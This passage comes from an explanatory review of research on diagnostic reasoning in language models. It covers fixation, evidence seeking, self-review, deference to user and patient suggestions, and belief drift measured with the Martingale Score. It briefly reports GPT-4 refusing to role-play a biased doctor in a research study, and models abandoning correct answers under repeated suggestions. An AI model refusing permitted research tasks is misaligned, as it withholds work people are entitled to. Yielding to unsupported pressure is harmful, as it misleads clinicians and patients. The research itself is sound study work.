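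Schmidgall and colleagues also tested how fixation affects the search for evidence by telling the doctor model to act out various cognitive biases. The diagnostic accuracy of Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model of the same period, fell from 37% to 29%. In some dialogues it fixated on a recent diagnosis and ignored new symptoms. GPT-4's accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, and it kept looking for information when the findings did not fit its first idea.

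The researchers introduced the bias deliberately, so this is more direct evidence than OncoRounds provides that fixation can impair the search, at least in a weak model. GPT-4's resistance is harder to interpret because it sometimes refused to play a biased doctor, and its results may reflect those refusals rather than an ability to overcome the bias.

### Evidence handed over and evidence sought

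MINT and OncoRounds suggest that models recover well from a wrong first diagnosis when they are given the evidence, but often fail to recover when they have to find it. Both studies tested three of the same models, which makes the comparison a little fairer. GPT-5 Mini corrected about 85% of its wrong first answers on MINT's licensing-exam cases but only three of eight in OncoRounds. GPT-OSS-20B corrected 80% in MINT and one of 11 in OncoRounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 does not fit the pattern, since it corrected about half in MINT and five of eight in OncoRounds.

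But the two studies differ in much more than who chooses the evidence. MINT uses multiple-choice exam questions, whereas OncoRounds uses new, highly specialised cases and requires the model to give a diagnosis in its own words, with finer detail each round. OncoRounds also counts a partially correct diagnosis as a failure to recover. Any of these differences could lower the recovery rate in OncoRounds, even if the models received every item of evidence without asking.

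*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gave models the evidence rather than having them search for it, but took that evidence from real emergency department notes. Physicians turned each of 194 cases into a sequence of findings with a short list of possible diagnoses. After each finding, the model had to say how that finding changed the likelihood of a diagnosis and rank the whole list again. Seven of the eight models finished with higher accuracy than when they received all the evidence at once. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 69.6% instead of 61.3%. The differences for some models were within the margin of error, but the results show no sign that having earlier opinions in the context did lasting harm.

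Mehandru and colleagues report that accuracy fell as evidence accumulated within a case, and they suggest that early ranking errors carried forward. This is difficult to reconcile with the step-by-step version's advantage. Perhaps later findings were harder to interpret, or reconsidering every diagnosis at each step compensated for the errors.

AgentClinic takes some of its cases from MedQA, the exam collection that MINT also draws on, but requires the doctor model to obtain the facts through conversation. For some models, accuracy fell to less than a tenth of what it was on the original questions. Three physicians who worked under the same conditions averaged 54%, with very wide variation, and GPT-4's score was close to that average. Diagnosing through a simulated conversation was evidently hard for people too, so it probably accounts for part of the models' loss of accuracy.

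None of these studies isolates the effect of letting the model choose its evidence. One way to test this would be to run each OncoRounds case twice with the same model, once letting it request evidence and once giving it every item in stages. A fresh model could then receive only the items requested in the first run, but not the first model's diagnosis. If both models made the same mistake, the selection of evidence would be a likely cause. If the fresh model got the diagnosis right, the first model probably had enough evidence and misread it.

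### Making a model keep looking

Concern about how models gather evidence predates these benchmarks. Chouayfati and colleagues cite 2024 work by Hager and colleagues as showing that models failed to follow diagnostic guidelines when they gathered information in stages. More recent work has tried to build disciplined evidence gathering into the system around the model.

Zeng, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *EviDx*, divide a patient's case into the sections of an electronic record and give the model a menu of them. At each step, the model updates its list of possible diagnoses with a probability for each. It then opens a section, consults medical literature through an assistant, or proposes to finish. A fixed rule decides whether it may finish, using two quantities:

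H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ and V = sections opened / sections available.

H is the entropy of the model's list of diagnoses. It measures in bits how spread out the probability is, and it is zero when one diagnosis has all the probability. The model may finish only when H is below one threshold and V is above another, but this rule doesn't specify where the model should look next. Both requirements loosen as the case goes on, and a step limit prevents an endless search.

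One test case was a patient with intestinal bleeding from a Meckel's diverticulum, a small pouch in the bowel wall. A scan for this condition had given a false negative. When the small model Ministral3-8B first tried to finish, its entropy was 1.16 bits, just above the limit of 1.15, and it had opened only 35% of the sections, so the rule blocked it from finishing. After the model looked further, its entropy fell to 0.88 bits and it gave the right diagnosis. Without the rule, it stopped early and got the diagnosis wrong.

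Zeng and colleagues tested seven models on 100 cases from each of three collections. The fairest test of the rule compares the full system with the same system without it. The rule raised the four large models' accuracy on open-ended diagnoses in all 12 comparisons, by between two and six percentage points. The three small models gained less than two points on average. A four-point gain means four more correct diagnoses per 100 patients, so any single result could be due to chance, but the consistency across the large models is encouraging.

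In the version without the rule, GPT-5.2 opened the record section by section and diagnosed 40%, 42% and 37% of cases correctly in the three collections, compared with 41%, 42% and 36% when it received the whole case at once. The other large models did about as well or better when they had to find the evidence themselves. They also retrieved between 86% and 96% of the facts the researchers' automated process marked as essential, far more than one would expect from the OncoRounds figures.

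The menu may be one reason, because it lists the available information, whereas a model in OncoRounds has to guess what it can request. The literature search may also have helped. Having to seek evidence doesn't always make a model less accurate, and the format of OncoRounds may explain part of the poor results there.

It is less clear why the stopping rule works. For the large models, the rule raised the share of essential facts retrieved by only about one to three and a half percentage points. Those few extra facts may have been decisive, but refusing to let the model stop may also help by making it reconsider. Issuing refusals at random, but equally often, would help separate the two explanations.

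The entropy half of the rule is also calculated from the model's own probabilities, so a confident mistake can pass it. A model that gives a wrong diagnosis 95% and a single alternative 5% has an entropy of about 0.29 bits, which passes easily, even though this is the kind of model it is most important to block. The coverage half doesn't depend on those probabilities, and it could force the examiner in the headache dialogue to look beyond stress and screen time. But it counts only how many sections the model has opened, so a model could satisfy it without reading the decisive result.

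## What happens when a model rereads and checks its own answer

The simplest check on a diagnosis is to have the same model review it before reporting it. The model gets no new facts about the patient during this review, whereas Fang and colleagues kept supplying facts that could expose an early mistake. If rereading its first answer raises the model's confidence in that answer, the model will tend to approve it even if it is wrong.

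### Showing a model its first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, ran the cleanest test of this so far. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google, 2,000 two-choice questions about the latitudes of cities, and calculated its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two options. They then asked each question again, either showing the model its first answer or replacing that answer with "xx".

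A language model in this setup has only its context, so deleting its earlier answer from the context removes it completely. Researchers can't hide a person's earlier answer from them in the same way, because people remember what they answered.

The second prompt also included made-up advice, attributed to another language model with a stated accuracy of between 50% and 100%. The adviser's answer agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or was blanked out. Averaged over all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its first answer 13.1% of the time when it could see that answer and 32.5% of the time when it could not.

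Most of those changes were responses to disagreement, so the version with blanked-out advice, which gave the model no new information between its two answers, is more informative. In that version, the model changed its answer roughly 12% of the time when its first answer was hidden (a figure implied by the published averages) and never when it was visible. The changes occurred because the model's output is partly random and sensitive to small changes in the prompt.

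Seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the answer hidden and the advice blank, its confidence was almost perfectly calibrated, so the increase made it overconfident. This directly supports the second part of the claim, that confidence rises without new evidence, although the task was very simple.

Further experiments help to explain why a model changes its answer less often when it can see that answer. In one, Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma abandoned the planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own correct answers, so it was not just copying what it saw. Another experiment used fictitious cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt. The model still changed its answer less often when it could see it (17.2% of the time, against 33.2%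 when it could not). This matters for diagnosis because a model reading a record also has the relevant facts in its prompt.

The effect disappeared in the last experiment, when the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model of similar size. Gemma changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, a difference that could be due to chance. So the model favoured the answer only when the prompt presented it as its own.

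GPT-4o and OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview showed the same bias. But all of these models are now old, and a city's latitude is a single fact, so recalling it doesn't require weighing conflicting findings as diagnosis does. No one seems to have published a clinical version of the experiment.

A clinical version would have to account for the work behind the first answer. Gemma gave its first answers without any working, so they deserved no extra weight when it checked them. When a model has worked through a long record, its earlier conclusion may deserve more weight than a quick second look.

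### Mistakes in the model's own text

A model reviewing its own diagnosis usually sees its earlier working, including any mistakes, as well as its answer. In the running-total experiment of Sinha and colleagues, models made more errors when their history already contained errors. Even without this effect, longer tasks are more likely to contain a mistake. If a model gets each step right with a fixed probability p, its chance of completing t steps without a mistake is pᵗ. At 99% accuracy per step, that chance falls to one half after about 69 steps.

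The models' accuracy at each step fell as the task went on, so they did worse than a fixed error rate would predict. Part of that decline remained when the researchers filled the history with correct answers only, so a long context does some harm by itself. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models stayed accurate when they only had to add one to a counter, but not when they had to keep a running total. The harm therefore seems to depend on how demanding each step is, and clinical reasoning is more demanding than either task.

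To review its work, a model has to notice a mistake instead of continuing from it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested whether models miss their own mistakes because they lack the knowledge to spot them. Tsui put the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. For example, when a user wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, a model corrected the sum and explained it, but when the same statement was in its own reply, it stopped there without comment.

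Tsui calls this gap the self-correction blind spot and measures it as

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's own text / share corrected in the user's text).

Fourteen open-weight models that do not reason before answering corrected an average of 64.5% fewer errors in their own text than when the same errors appeared in a user's text. At that rate, a model that corrected 80 of 100 errors in a user's text would correct only about 28 in its own. This blind spot was smaller in Claude Sonnet 4, at 41.4%.

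The blind spot seems to come from the examples that developers use to train models to converse, which rarely contain a mistake followed by a correction. In several widely used collections, the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "however". In two collections generated by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models had the necessary knowledge but were not using it.

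Planted errors, however, may be easier to spot than real ones. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This makes sense because a model tends to avoid mistakes it would easily recognise, so the ones it does make are disproportionately those it can't. Removing the blind spot would therefore probably leave most of a model's real errors in place.

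Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, varied the apparent source of an error more widely. They put a false claim in a model's reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In other versions, they added an exact copy of the claim and labelled it as a message from the user, the output of a calculator or an entry in the system's memory. With the most effective label, the rate at which models explicitly rejected the claim rose by 23 to 93 percentage points in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. Claude Sonnet 4's rate, for example, rose from 53% to 93%. GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons before answering, already rejected 77% of the false claims, and its improvement was within the margin of error.

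Some of the improvement probably came from the copy repeating the claim, which drew the model's attention to it. In one model, Chen and colleagues found that marking off the claim without a label explained part of the effect, and that the label added more. Models also often worked out the right answer without mentioning the false claim. The relabelling therefore did more to make errors visible than to improve final answers. This could still help a doctor who reads the reasoning and needs to know which parts to distrust.

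Starting a new session for the review keeps the diagnosis from appearing as the model's own output. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends this but does not measure the blind spot directly. A new session also removes the earlier mistakes from the context, unless someone pastes the old reasoning back in. However, the reviewer is still the same model, with the same gaps in its knowledge.

### Three ways for a model to check itself

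The simplest method is voting, in which the system runs the model several times on the same record, with some randomness in its choice of words, and reports the most common diagnosis. Each run is done without access to the other answers, so they can't bias it. Voting removes occasional mistakes, but not those the model makes in most runs. If seven out of ten runs attributed the drugs in the Kaposi sarcoma case to HIV, the system would report that mistake as its answer.

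In critique and revision, the model writes a diagnosis with its reasons, is told to look for faults, and then rewrites the diagnosis based on its own criticism. The cycle can repeat until the model finds no more faults. This is closest to what people usually mean when they ask a model to check its work.

In a third approach, the model lists the factual questions that its reasoning depends on, answers each one, and revises the diagnosis if the answers don't support it. In the Kaposi case, one question might be which patients take co-trimoxazole and valaciclovir together. Zhang and colleagues did something similar when they asked GPT-4, in a new session, whether 9677 is divisible by 13. The approach would probably work best if the model answered each question without seeing the diagnosis, which could otherwise influence the answers.

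### Self-review on medical questions

Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?*, tested critique and revision on three sets of multiple-choice questions. These were MedQA, HeadQA, which comes from Spanish medical exams, and PubMedQA, which asks about the findings of research abstracts. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini first answered each question with written reasoning. A second prompt then gave the model the question, its previous answer and its reasoning, with instructions to act as a critical reviewer. The model could accept its previous answer or write a new one, for up to ten rounds. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

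| Question set | Questions | GPT-4o, first answer | GPT-4o, after review | GPT-4o-mini, first answer | GPT-4o-mini, after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 87.8 | 88.8 | 74.8 | 76.0 |
| HeadQA | 244 | 91.4 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 79.1 |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 70.8 | 69.0 | 71.6 | 69.6 |

Self-checking changed accuracy very little. GPT-4o gained about 13 correct answers out of 1,273 on MedQA and lost nine out of 500 on PubMedQA, and either change could be due to chance. More rounds of checking did not help. Accuracy usually settled after the first few, though GPT-4o-mini's on MedQA rose and fell without a clear trend.

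GPT-4o accepted its first answer unchanged in over 85% of cases on every question set. This is reasonable on MedQA, where nearly 88% of its answers were right. But on PubMedQA, more than 29% of its first answers were wrong, and it revised fewer than 15% of all answers. Even if every answer it revised was wrong, at least 48% of the wrong answers passed the first review.

The blind spot is unlikely to be the main reason, because the review prompt put the previous answer in the user's message, which, based on Tsui's results, should have made errors easier to spot. The model may have accepted the same reasoning a second time. The two models are from 2024 and don't reason at length before answering, so newer ones could do better.

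### When a second look breaks a correct answer

A small net change can hide many answers that went from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Zhan and colleagues don't report how many went from right to wrong, but studies outside medicine do.

In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models on mathematics, science and common-sense questions. After answering, each model judged whether its answer was correct. If it judged the answer wrong, it looked for the first faulty step and redid the reasoning from there. The researchers also had each model make the judgement nine times and tried three rules for combining the verdicts. The table gives percentages averaged over models and rounds. The last two columns are percentages of the initially right and initially wrong answers, respectively.

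| When the model redoes its answer | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers left alone | Right answers broken | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check finds an error | 68.3 | 66.9 | 10.9 | 6.2 |
| Any of nine checks finds one | 94.6 | 30.9 | 21.4 | 8.1 |
| Most of the nine find one | 70.2 | 69.9 | 12.7 | 6.3 |
| All nine find one | 34.7 | 94.6 | 6.0 | 3.5 |

Every rule made a larger share of right answers wrong than it made wrong answers right. The harm would be greater for a more accurate model, because it has more right answers that a check could change. If a model were right about 80 patients in 100, a single check at these rates would make about nine correct diagnoses wrong and correct one wrong diagnosis. Taking the majority of nine checks made almost no difference, which suggests that the nine repeated the same misjudgements. Making the rule stricter or looser reduced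 one kind of mistake but increased the other.

The models were much better at correcting errors when the researchers first identified which answers were wrong. The same procedure then improved accuracy by 20% to 40%. This fits the conclusion of an earlier survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), that self-correction works on tasks where reliable outside feedback is available.

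Samanta and colleagues then limited the damage by restoring the first answer whenever the model had flagged an error but could not locate it, or had used up its attempts without approving any answer. These two cases accounted for most of the correct answers that the method had made wrong. With this safeguard, the method fixed more answers than it broke, and it did better than both critique-and-revision and verification questions for every model except the smallest Llama. A hospital system could follow the same rule and keep the original diagnosis unless the reviewing model can point to a specific fault and then approves the alternative. This rule would also protect a wrong first diagnosis.

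When a model reviews its own answer and changes it from right to wrong, the most common reason seems to be that it sees an error that isn't there. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of questions on materials science, five models that do not reason before answering reviewed their answers and made 342 worse and 233 better. In 69.6% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had found a fault that did not exist. When an answer was wrong both before and after review, the model had most often repeated it (56.1%). Review did the most harm on easy questions, where more of the original answers were right.

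Recognising an error and correcting it are also partly separate abilities. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three older models their own wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 identified 82% of them as wrong but corrected only 27%. Claude 3 Haiku identified only 10% as wrong but corrected 29% when asked to check and fix its work. Some apparent self-corrections may therefore be second attempts that happen to succeed. The strongest model corrected the smallest share of its errors, but it made only 30, so the difference could be chance.

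### Tasks where self-review helps

Some recent results are much more favourable. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Gemini Pro, on logic puzzles, difficult reasoning questions, expert exam questions and word games. Taken together, the models did better on every benchmark after reviewing their own answers.

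The improvement was largest on puzzles that ask for a set of true-or-false values satisfying a long formula. Self-review removed about two-thirds of the errors on these puzzles and turned a right answer into a wrong one in at most 2.1% of cases. Although the puzzles are hard to solve, the model can easily check an answer by substituting its values into the formula. In the collection of reasoning questions, the models also gained more on tasks whose answers were easier to check.

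The expert exam questions, from Humanity's Last Exam, are more like diagnosis, and the results on them were less encouraging. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 11.0% to 13.5%, a gain small enough to be chance. It changed right answers to wrong ones on 8.5% of all questions, more than three-quarters of those it had first got right, and changed wrong answers to right ones on another 11.0%. This looks more like guessing again than correcting mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more stable, but it still changed about 27% of its right answers to wrong ones and finished only 1.2 points higher.

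Some parts of a diagnosis are easy for a model to check, such as whether a laboratory value is in the record or a drug dose is within the usual range. It is harder to check whether a nodule and a medication list point to Kaposi sarcoma or a returning lymphoma, because judging the answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

### Using a different model as the checker

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared models checking their own answers with models checking each other's. They used 37 open-weight models and nine sets of problems, ranging from Sudoku to science questions. For each pair, they estimated how much accuracy would improve if one model kept trying until the other approved its answer.

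Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from a checker in the same family, and most from a checker in a different family. A checker was also more likely to accept a wrong answer when its own solutions were similar to those of the model it was checking. This is some of the best evidence that checking helps more when the checker's mistakes are independent of the answering model's.

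Training a model to reason made it better at solving problems but worse at checking its own solutions. Part of the explanation may be that such models already check their work as they go, which leaves fewer errors for a second review to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the outputs from Qwen3 models, but in 1–2% of those from the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. This self-checking may also explain why Qwen3 models resisted the errors in their history in the running-total experiment.

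These results may not carry over to diagnosis. None of the tasks was clinical, and checking helped less on questions that depend on factual knowledge than on mathematics and logic. Model family is also a loose measure of independence. Lu and colleagues counted Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, although the same company makes both. In the Kaposi sarcoma case, models from two different companies made the same mistake.

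### Giving way to a suggestion

A model can approve its own answer too easily when it reviews it, but it also often gives way too easily when something contradicts it. The experiment with city latitudes shows both problems in the same model.

Kumaran and colleagues calculated how far the invented adviser's disagreement should have lowered Gemma's confidence, given the adviser's stated accuracy. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, its confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as it should have. Agreement raised confidence by only about 10% more than it should have. Gemma should have ignored an adviser that was right 50% of the time on two-option questions, since that is no better than chance. But it usually adopted such an adviser's answer unless its confidence in its own answer was above about 0.77.

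When Gemma could see its own answer, it gave way to disagreement 39.2% of the time, averaged over all levels of accuracy, compared with 85.0% when the answer was hidden. Its bias toward its own answer partly offset its bias toward accepting disagreement, but there is no reason to expect the two to balance in general. A system that hides the first diagnosis to avoid the first bias could make the second worse if its reviewer also sees a critic's opinion.

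Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, tested 17 models for the same weakness on two sets of medical exam questions, including MedQA, and on clinical cases from the journals of the American Medical Association. The model first chose between the right answer and one wrong one. The user then suggested the remaining wrong answers one at a time, without arguing for them, and each time asked the model to stick or switch. A model passed only if it kept the right answer to the end.

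In a second test, the researchers removed the right answer, so the model should have kept choosing "none of the above". In a third, a model that had correctly chosen "none of the above" received one more suggestion, either right or wrong. The table shows MedQA results for four of the models, in percentages.

| Model | Correct with all options at once | Kept the right answer | Kept "none of the above" | Switched to a right suggestion | Switched to a wrong suggestion |
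|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5 | 89.8 | 69.5 | 93.1 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o | 85.5 | 80.0 | 41.0 | 92.0 | 15.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6 | 56.3 | 32.7 | 91.8 | 38.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 70.2 | 5.9 | 6.1 | 47.7 | 49.2 |

GPT-5.2, the newest model in the study, lost almost no accuracy under this kind of pressure when it had a correct answer to keep. It was less reliable when the right response was to reject every option. On the journal cases, which are harder, it kept "none of the above" to the end only 49.0% of the time and adopted 20.1% of wrong suggestions. If a doctor keeps proposing diagnoses to a model that has rightly declined to commit, the model could eventually agree to a wrong one.

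Guo and colleagues report large drops in abstention, averaging about 32 percentage points on MedQA. These drops are hard to interpret because the starting figures in their abstention table are identical to the models' ordinary accuracy scores. The final rates in the table above don't depend on those starting figures.

The results for Qwen3 32B may also reflect random switching rather than deference to the user. The model switched to right and wrong suggestions about equally often, and it kept its answer about 6% of the time on MedQA and 13% on the other two sets. A model with a 50% chance of switching at each turn would keep its answer through four turns 6.25% of the time and through three turns 12.5% of the time. Since the researchers required direct answers without reasoning, the model may have had trouble with the format. Two smaller Qwen3 models produced almost the same numbers.

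### A patient with a firm opinion

Suggestions can also come from patients. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) had GPT-4o-mini play patients based on 1,273 MedQA cases. In the biased version, the patient was convinced of a plausible but wrong explanation. The patient still mentioned the facts that contradicted it, but played them down. Six models each held a three-round consultation and then chose one of four answers.

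Accuracy was 7 to 39 percentage points lower with biased patients than with unbiased ones. GPT-4o fell from 82.3% to 73.8%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 64.0% to 25.0%, the same as random guessing. Of GPT-3.5 Turbo's wrong answers, 81.0% matched the patient's belief, compared with about a third if its mistakes had been unrelated to that belief.

All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that their patients were more insistent than most real ones. Still, the error has the same structure as in the Kaposi case, except that the early hypothesis comes from the patient.

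Instructions helped only a little. Telling the models to consider all relevant medical aspects raised accuracy by 2.5 to 5.5 points. Warning them about patients' biases raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy by 7.8 points but lowered it for two other models. Asking them to separate objective facts from the patient's opinions lowered accuracy in four of the six models.

Zuo and colleagues then gave the finished transcript to a separate reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-mini, and had it choose the answer. This raised accuracy with biased patients by about 10 to 39 percentage points for five of the six models. GPT-4o's accuracy fell slightly, from 73.8% to 72.8%. Zuo and colleagues say the gains recovered most or all of the accuracy lost to bias, but o1-mini was also better at diagnosis and improved the results with unbiased patients.

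A fairer measure is o1-mini's own loss when the transcript came from a biased patient, which was between 5.5 and 14.8 points depending on which model had held the conversation. When o1-mini talked to the patients itself, it lost only 2.1 points. With GPT-4o's transcripts it lost 12.4 points, more than the 8.5 GPT-4o lost when making its own diagnoses.

The second model had not taken part in the conversation, but it was less independent than it seemed because its only evidence was a transcript that the first model had helped shape with its questions and replies. Giving o1-mini only the patient's side of the transcript would show how much of the loss came from the first model's replies.

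## How to tell drift from a justified change of mind

A model that reviews a diagnosis may change it for good or bad reasons, and the text it writes often doesn't show which. Probability theory provides a standard for judging the change, since it requires confidence to move only as far as the evidence warrants.

### Counting a finding more than once

Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a diagnosis is right divided by the probability that it is wrong:

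odds after a finding = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a finding is if the diagnosis is right than if it is wrong. Suppose a diagnosis has a probability of 30%, or odds of 3 to 7, and a finding has a likelihood ratio of 2. The finding raises the odds to 6 to 7, a probability of 46%. The model then reads the same finding again in a referral letter and in its own summary, and counts it both times. The odds double twice more, to 24 to 7, and the probability reaches 77%. The evidence still justifies only 46%, so the rise from 46% to 77% is drift.

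A model can count the same evidence twice without literally repeating it. In the Kaposi sarcoma case, the same kinds of patient take co-trimoxazole and valaciclovir, so the second drug adds little evidence to the first. A model that treats them as separate clues counts much of the same evidence twice. A model can also count its own conclusions as evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 suspected Kaposi sarcoma because of the nodule, and may have read the drugs as a sign of HIV partly because of that suspicion. If it then took HIV as further support for Kaposi sarcoma, it counted the nodule twice.

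Experiments show that models' confidence can change when it shouldn't. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma became more confident in an answer just from being shown that the answer was its own. Confidence can also drift down, as in *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), where irrelevant evidence lowered it under most methods of measurement.

A change of mind on an unchanged record can still be reasonable, because a model may fail to use a laboratory result on its first reading and use it on the second. Bayes' rule doesn't allow for this, since it describes a reasoner that takes in all the evidence at once. Such a correction is hard to distinguish from drift in a single case, but drift can produce a pattern across many cases.

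### Changes of belief that one can predict

A rational reasoner cannot predict the direction of its next change of belief. If it expected to be surer tomorrow, it would already have reason to be surer today. Statisticians call this the martingale property and write it as

E[b₁ | b₀] = b₀,

where b₀ is the present belief, b₁ is the later one, and E means the average over everything that might happen in between.

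Before a model checks for a finding, its probability for a diagnosis should equal the average of the probabilities it could reach afterward, weighted by how likely each result is. Suppose, as an invented example, that the model starts at 30%, and that 60% of patients with the disease have the finding and 30% of other patients do, a likelihood ratio of 2. The probability of seeing the finding is then 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 39%. If the finding is present, the probability of the diagnosis rises to 46%, and if it is absent, the probability falls to 20%. The weighted average of the two is 30%, where the model started.

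We can look for drift even while new results are arriving, because the changes in probability should average out across patients. Among many patients whose diagnosis starts at 70% probability, some should rise and others fall, but the average change should be zero.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the property into a measurement. They take many questions, record a model's belief before and after reasoning, and fit a straight line to the change:

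b₁ − b₀ = β₀ + β₁b₀ + error.

The Martingale Score is the slope β₁, which equals the covariance of the change in belief with the initial belief, divided by the variance of the initial belief. If the average change is zero at every initial belief, the covariance is zero and so is the score. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

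A model that treats its own first opinion as fresh evidence would have a positive score. It would square its odds, moving 70% to 84% and 30% to 16%, a slope of about 0.72. But a model that counted every new finding three times, whether for or against the diagnosis, would have a negative score. With the invented finding above, its average belief would move from 30% to 35% and from 70% to 63%. The score can therefore miss some kinds of double counting, and a model that made both mistakes could score zero.

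### What the Martingale Score found

He and colleagues tested six models in three domains. The models forecast real events, judged contested opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and decided whether a conference should accept a research paper, given its abstract and reviews. They either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. The table gives the scores when the models received no special instructions, and an asterisk marks those statistically distinguishable from zero.

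| Model | Forecasts, step by step | Forecasts, debate | Opinions, step by step | Opinions, debate | Paper review, step by step | Paper review, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | −0.044 | 0.067* | 0.094 | 0.073* | 0.189* |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021* | 0.056 | 0.050* | 0.085 | 0.068* | 0.037 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034* | −0.093 | 0.116* | 0.074 | 0.103* | 0.134 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076* | −0.020 | 0.121* | 0.097 | 0.101* | 0.088 |
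| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035* | 0.008 | 0.142* | 0.090 | 0.089* | 0.117 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018* | 0.010 | 0.104* | 0.110* | 0.082* | 0.175* |

These scores are for a single step of reasoning. At a score of 0.10, a belief that starts at 80% rises 5 percentage points more per step than one that starts at 30%, so the effect could add up over a long argument.

The researchers repeated the tests, once telling models to think critically and once telling them to argue only for their existing belief. Of the 54 scores for step-by-step reasoning, 51 were positive. The scores averaged 0.037 for forecasts and about 0.10 for opinions. The published average for paper review is 0.086, but it seems to ignore minus signs, and including them gives 0.057. All three negative scores came from models told to argue only for their existing belief, an instruction that should have made the scores more positive. Telling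 models to think critically made almost no difference on average.

DeepSeek R1, the only one of the six models trained to reason at length, showed less entrenchment than the others after He and colleagues adjusted for domain, method and instructions. One reasoning model is too few to generalise from, and all six models are now old.

He et al. conclude that debate reduces entrenchment. The forecasting results fit that conclusion, since none of the 18 debate scores was distinguishable from zero. In paper review, however, the scores averaged 0.14 with debate, more than twice the average for step-by-step reasoning.

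For forecasts, the researchers could also check accuracy using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Combinations of model, method and instructions with Martingale Scores further from zero had worse (higher) Brier scores. With step-by-step reasoning, a Martingale Score near zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly below 0.25, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to a Brier score above 0.25.

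He and colleagues describe this link as causal, but some of the models were instructed to ignore opposing arguments, which could have directly worsened their forecasts. The study did not establish the same link for paper review, possibly because acceptance decisions are inconsistent.

None of the three domains was clinical. GPT-4o, rather than the reasoning model, supplied the beliefs by reading each argument and giving its own probability estimate after every step. The score therefore measures how the argument changed an outside reader's belief, which may differ from how sure the reasoning model was.

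GPT-4o also received all the steps in one list. If the later steps influenced its first estimate, that would raise the score, whereas random error in the first estimate would lower it. Two people each did the same task on about 20 problems, and their estimates correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.88 and 0.72. That suggests GPT-4o interprets arguments much as people do, but it doesn't rule out either problem.

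### Could cautious first answers explain it?

A model whose first answers were too cautious would also have a positive score if it then corrected them. Suppose the evidence supports 80% for one diagnosis and 20% for another, but the model first says 65% and 35%. If reasoning brings it to the right figures, the higher probability rises by 15 points and the lower one falls by 15, which gives a slope of 1. Much less caution would be enough to match the published scores. A model that first said 78% instead of 80%, and was too close to 50% in the same proportion elsewhere, would score 0.07 if it corrected itself in one step.

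Such a model violates the martingale property because its first answer is underconfident, so the later rise in confidence is an improvement. He et al. did not test this explanation. It fits their finding that reasoning moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth on average, but high scores went with worse forecasts, which fits harmful entrenchment better. Both could be happening, and comparing the calibration of the first and last beliefs would help to separate them.

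A Martingale Score of zero doesn't show that a model reasons well. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) notes that a fully Bayesian reasoner must satisfy the martingale property, but that satisfying it does not guarantee well-calibrated confidence. A model that assigns 90% probability to a wrong diagnosis and never revises it would score zero, because its confidence doesn't change predictably. The score can therefore help test whether confidence rises without evidence, but not whether wrong diagnoses persist.

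### What passing a check is worth

A reviewer's approval is itself a finding, so Bayes' rule applies to it. Its likelihood ratio is

chance of passing a right diagnosis / chance of passing a wrong one.

In a hypothetical example, a diagnosis is 70% likely to be right and goes through one of two checks. The lenient check passes 95% of right diagnoses and 85% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.12, so its approval raises the probability only to 72%. The strict check passes 90% of right diagnoses and 30% of wrong ones, a ratio of 3, so its approval raises the probability to 88%. The lenient check rejects fewer right diagnoses, but its approval is very weak evidence that a diagnosis is right.

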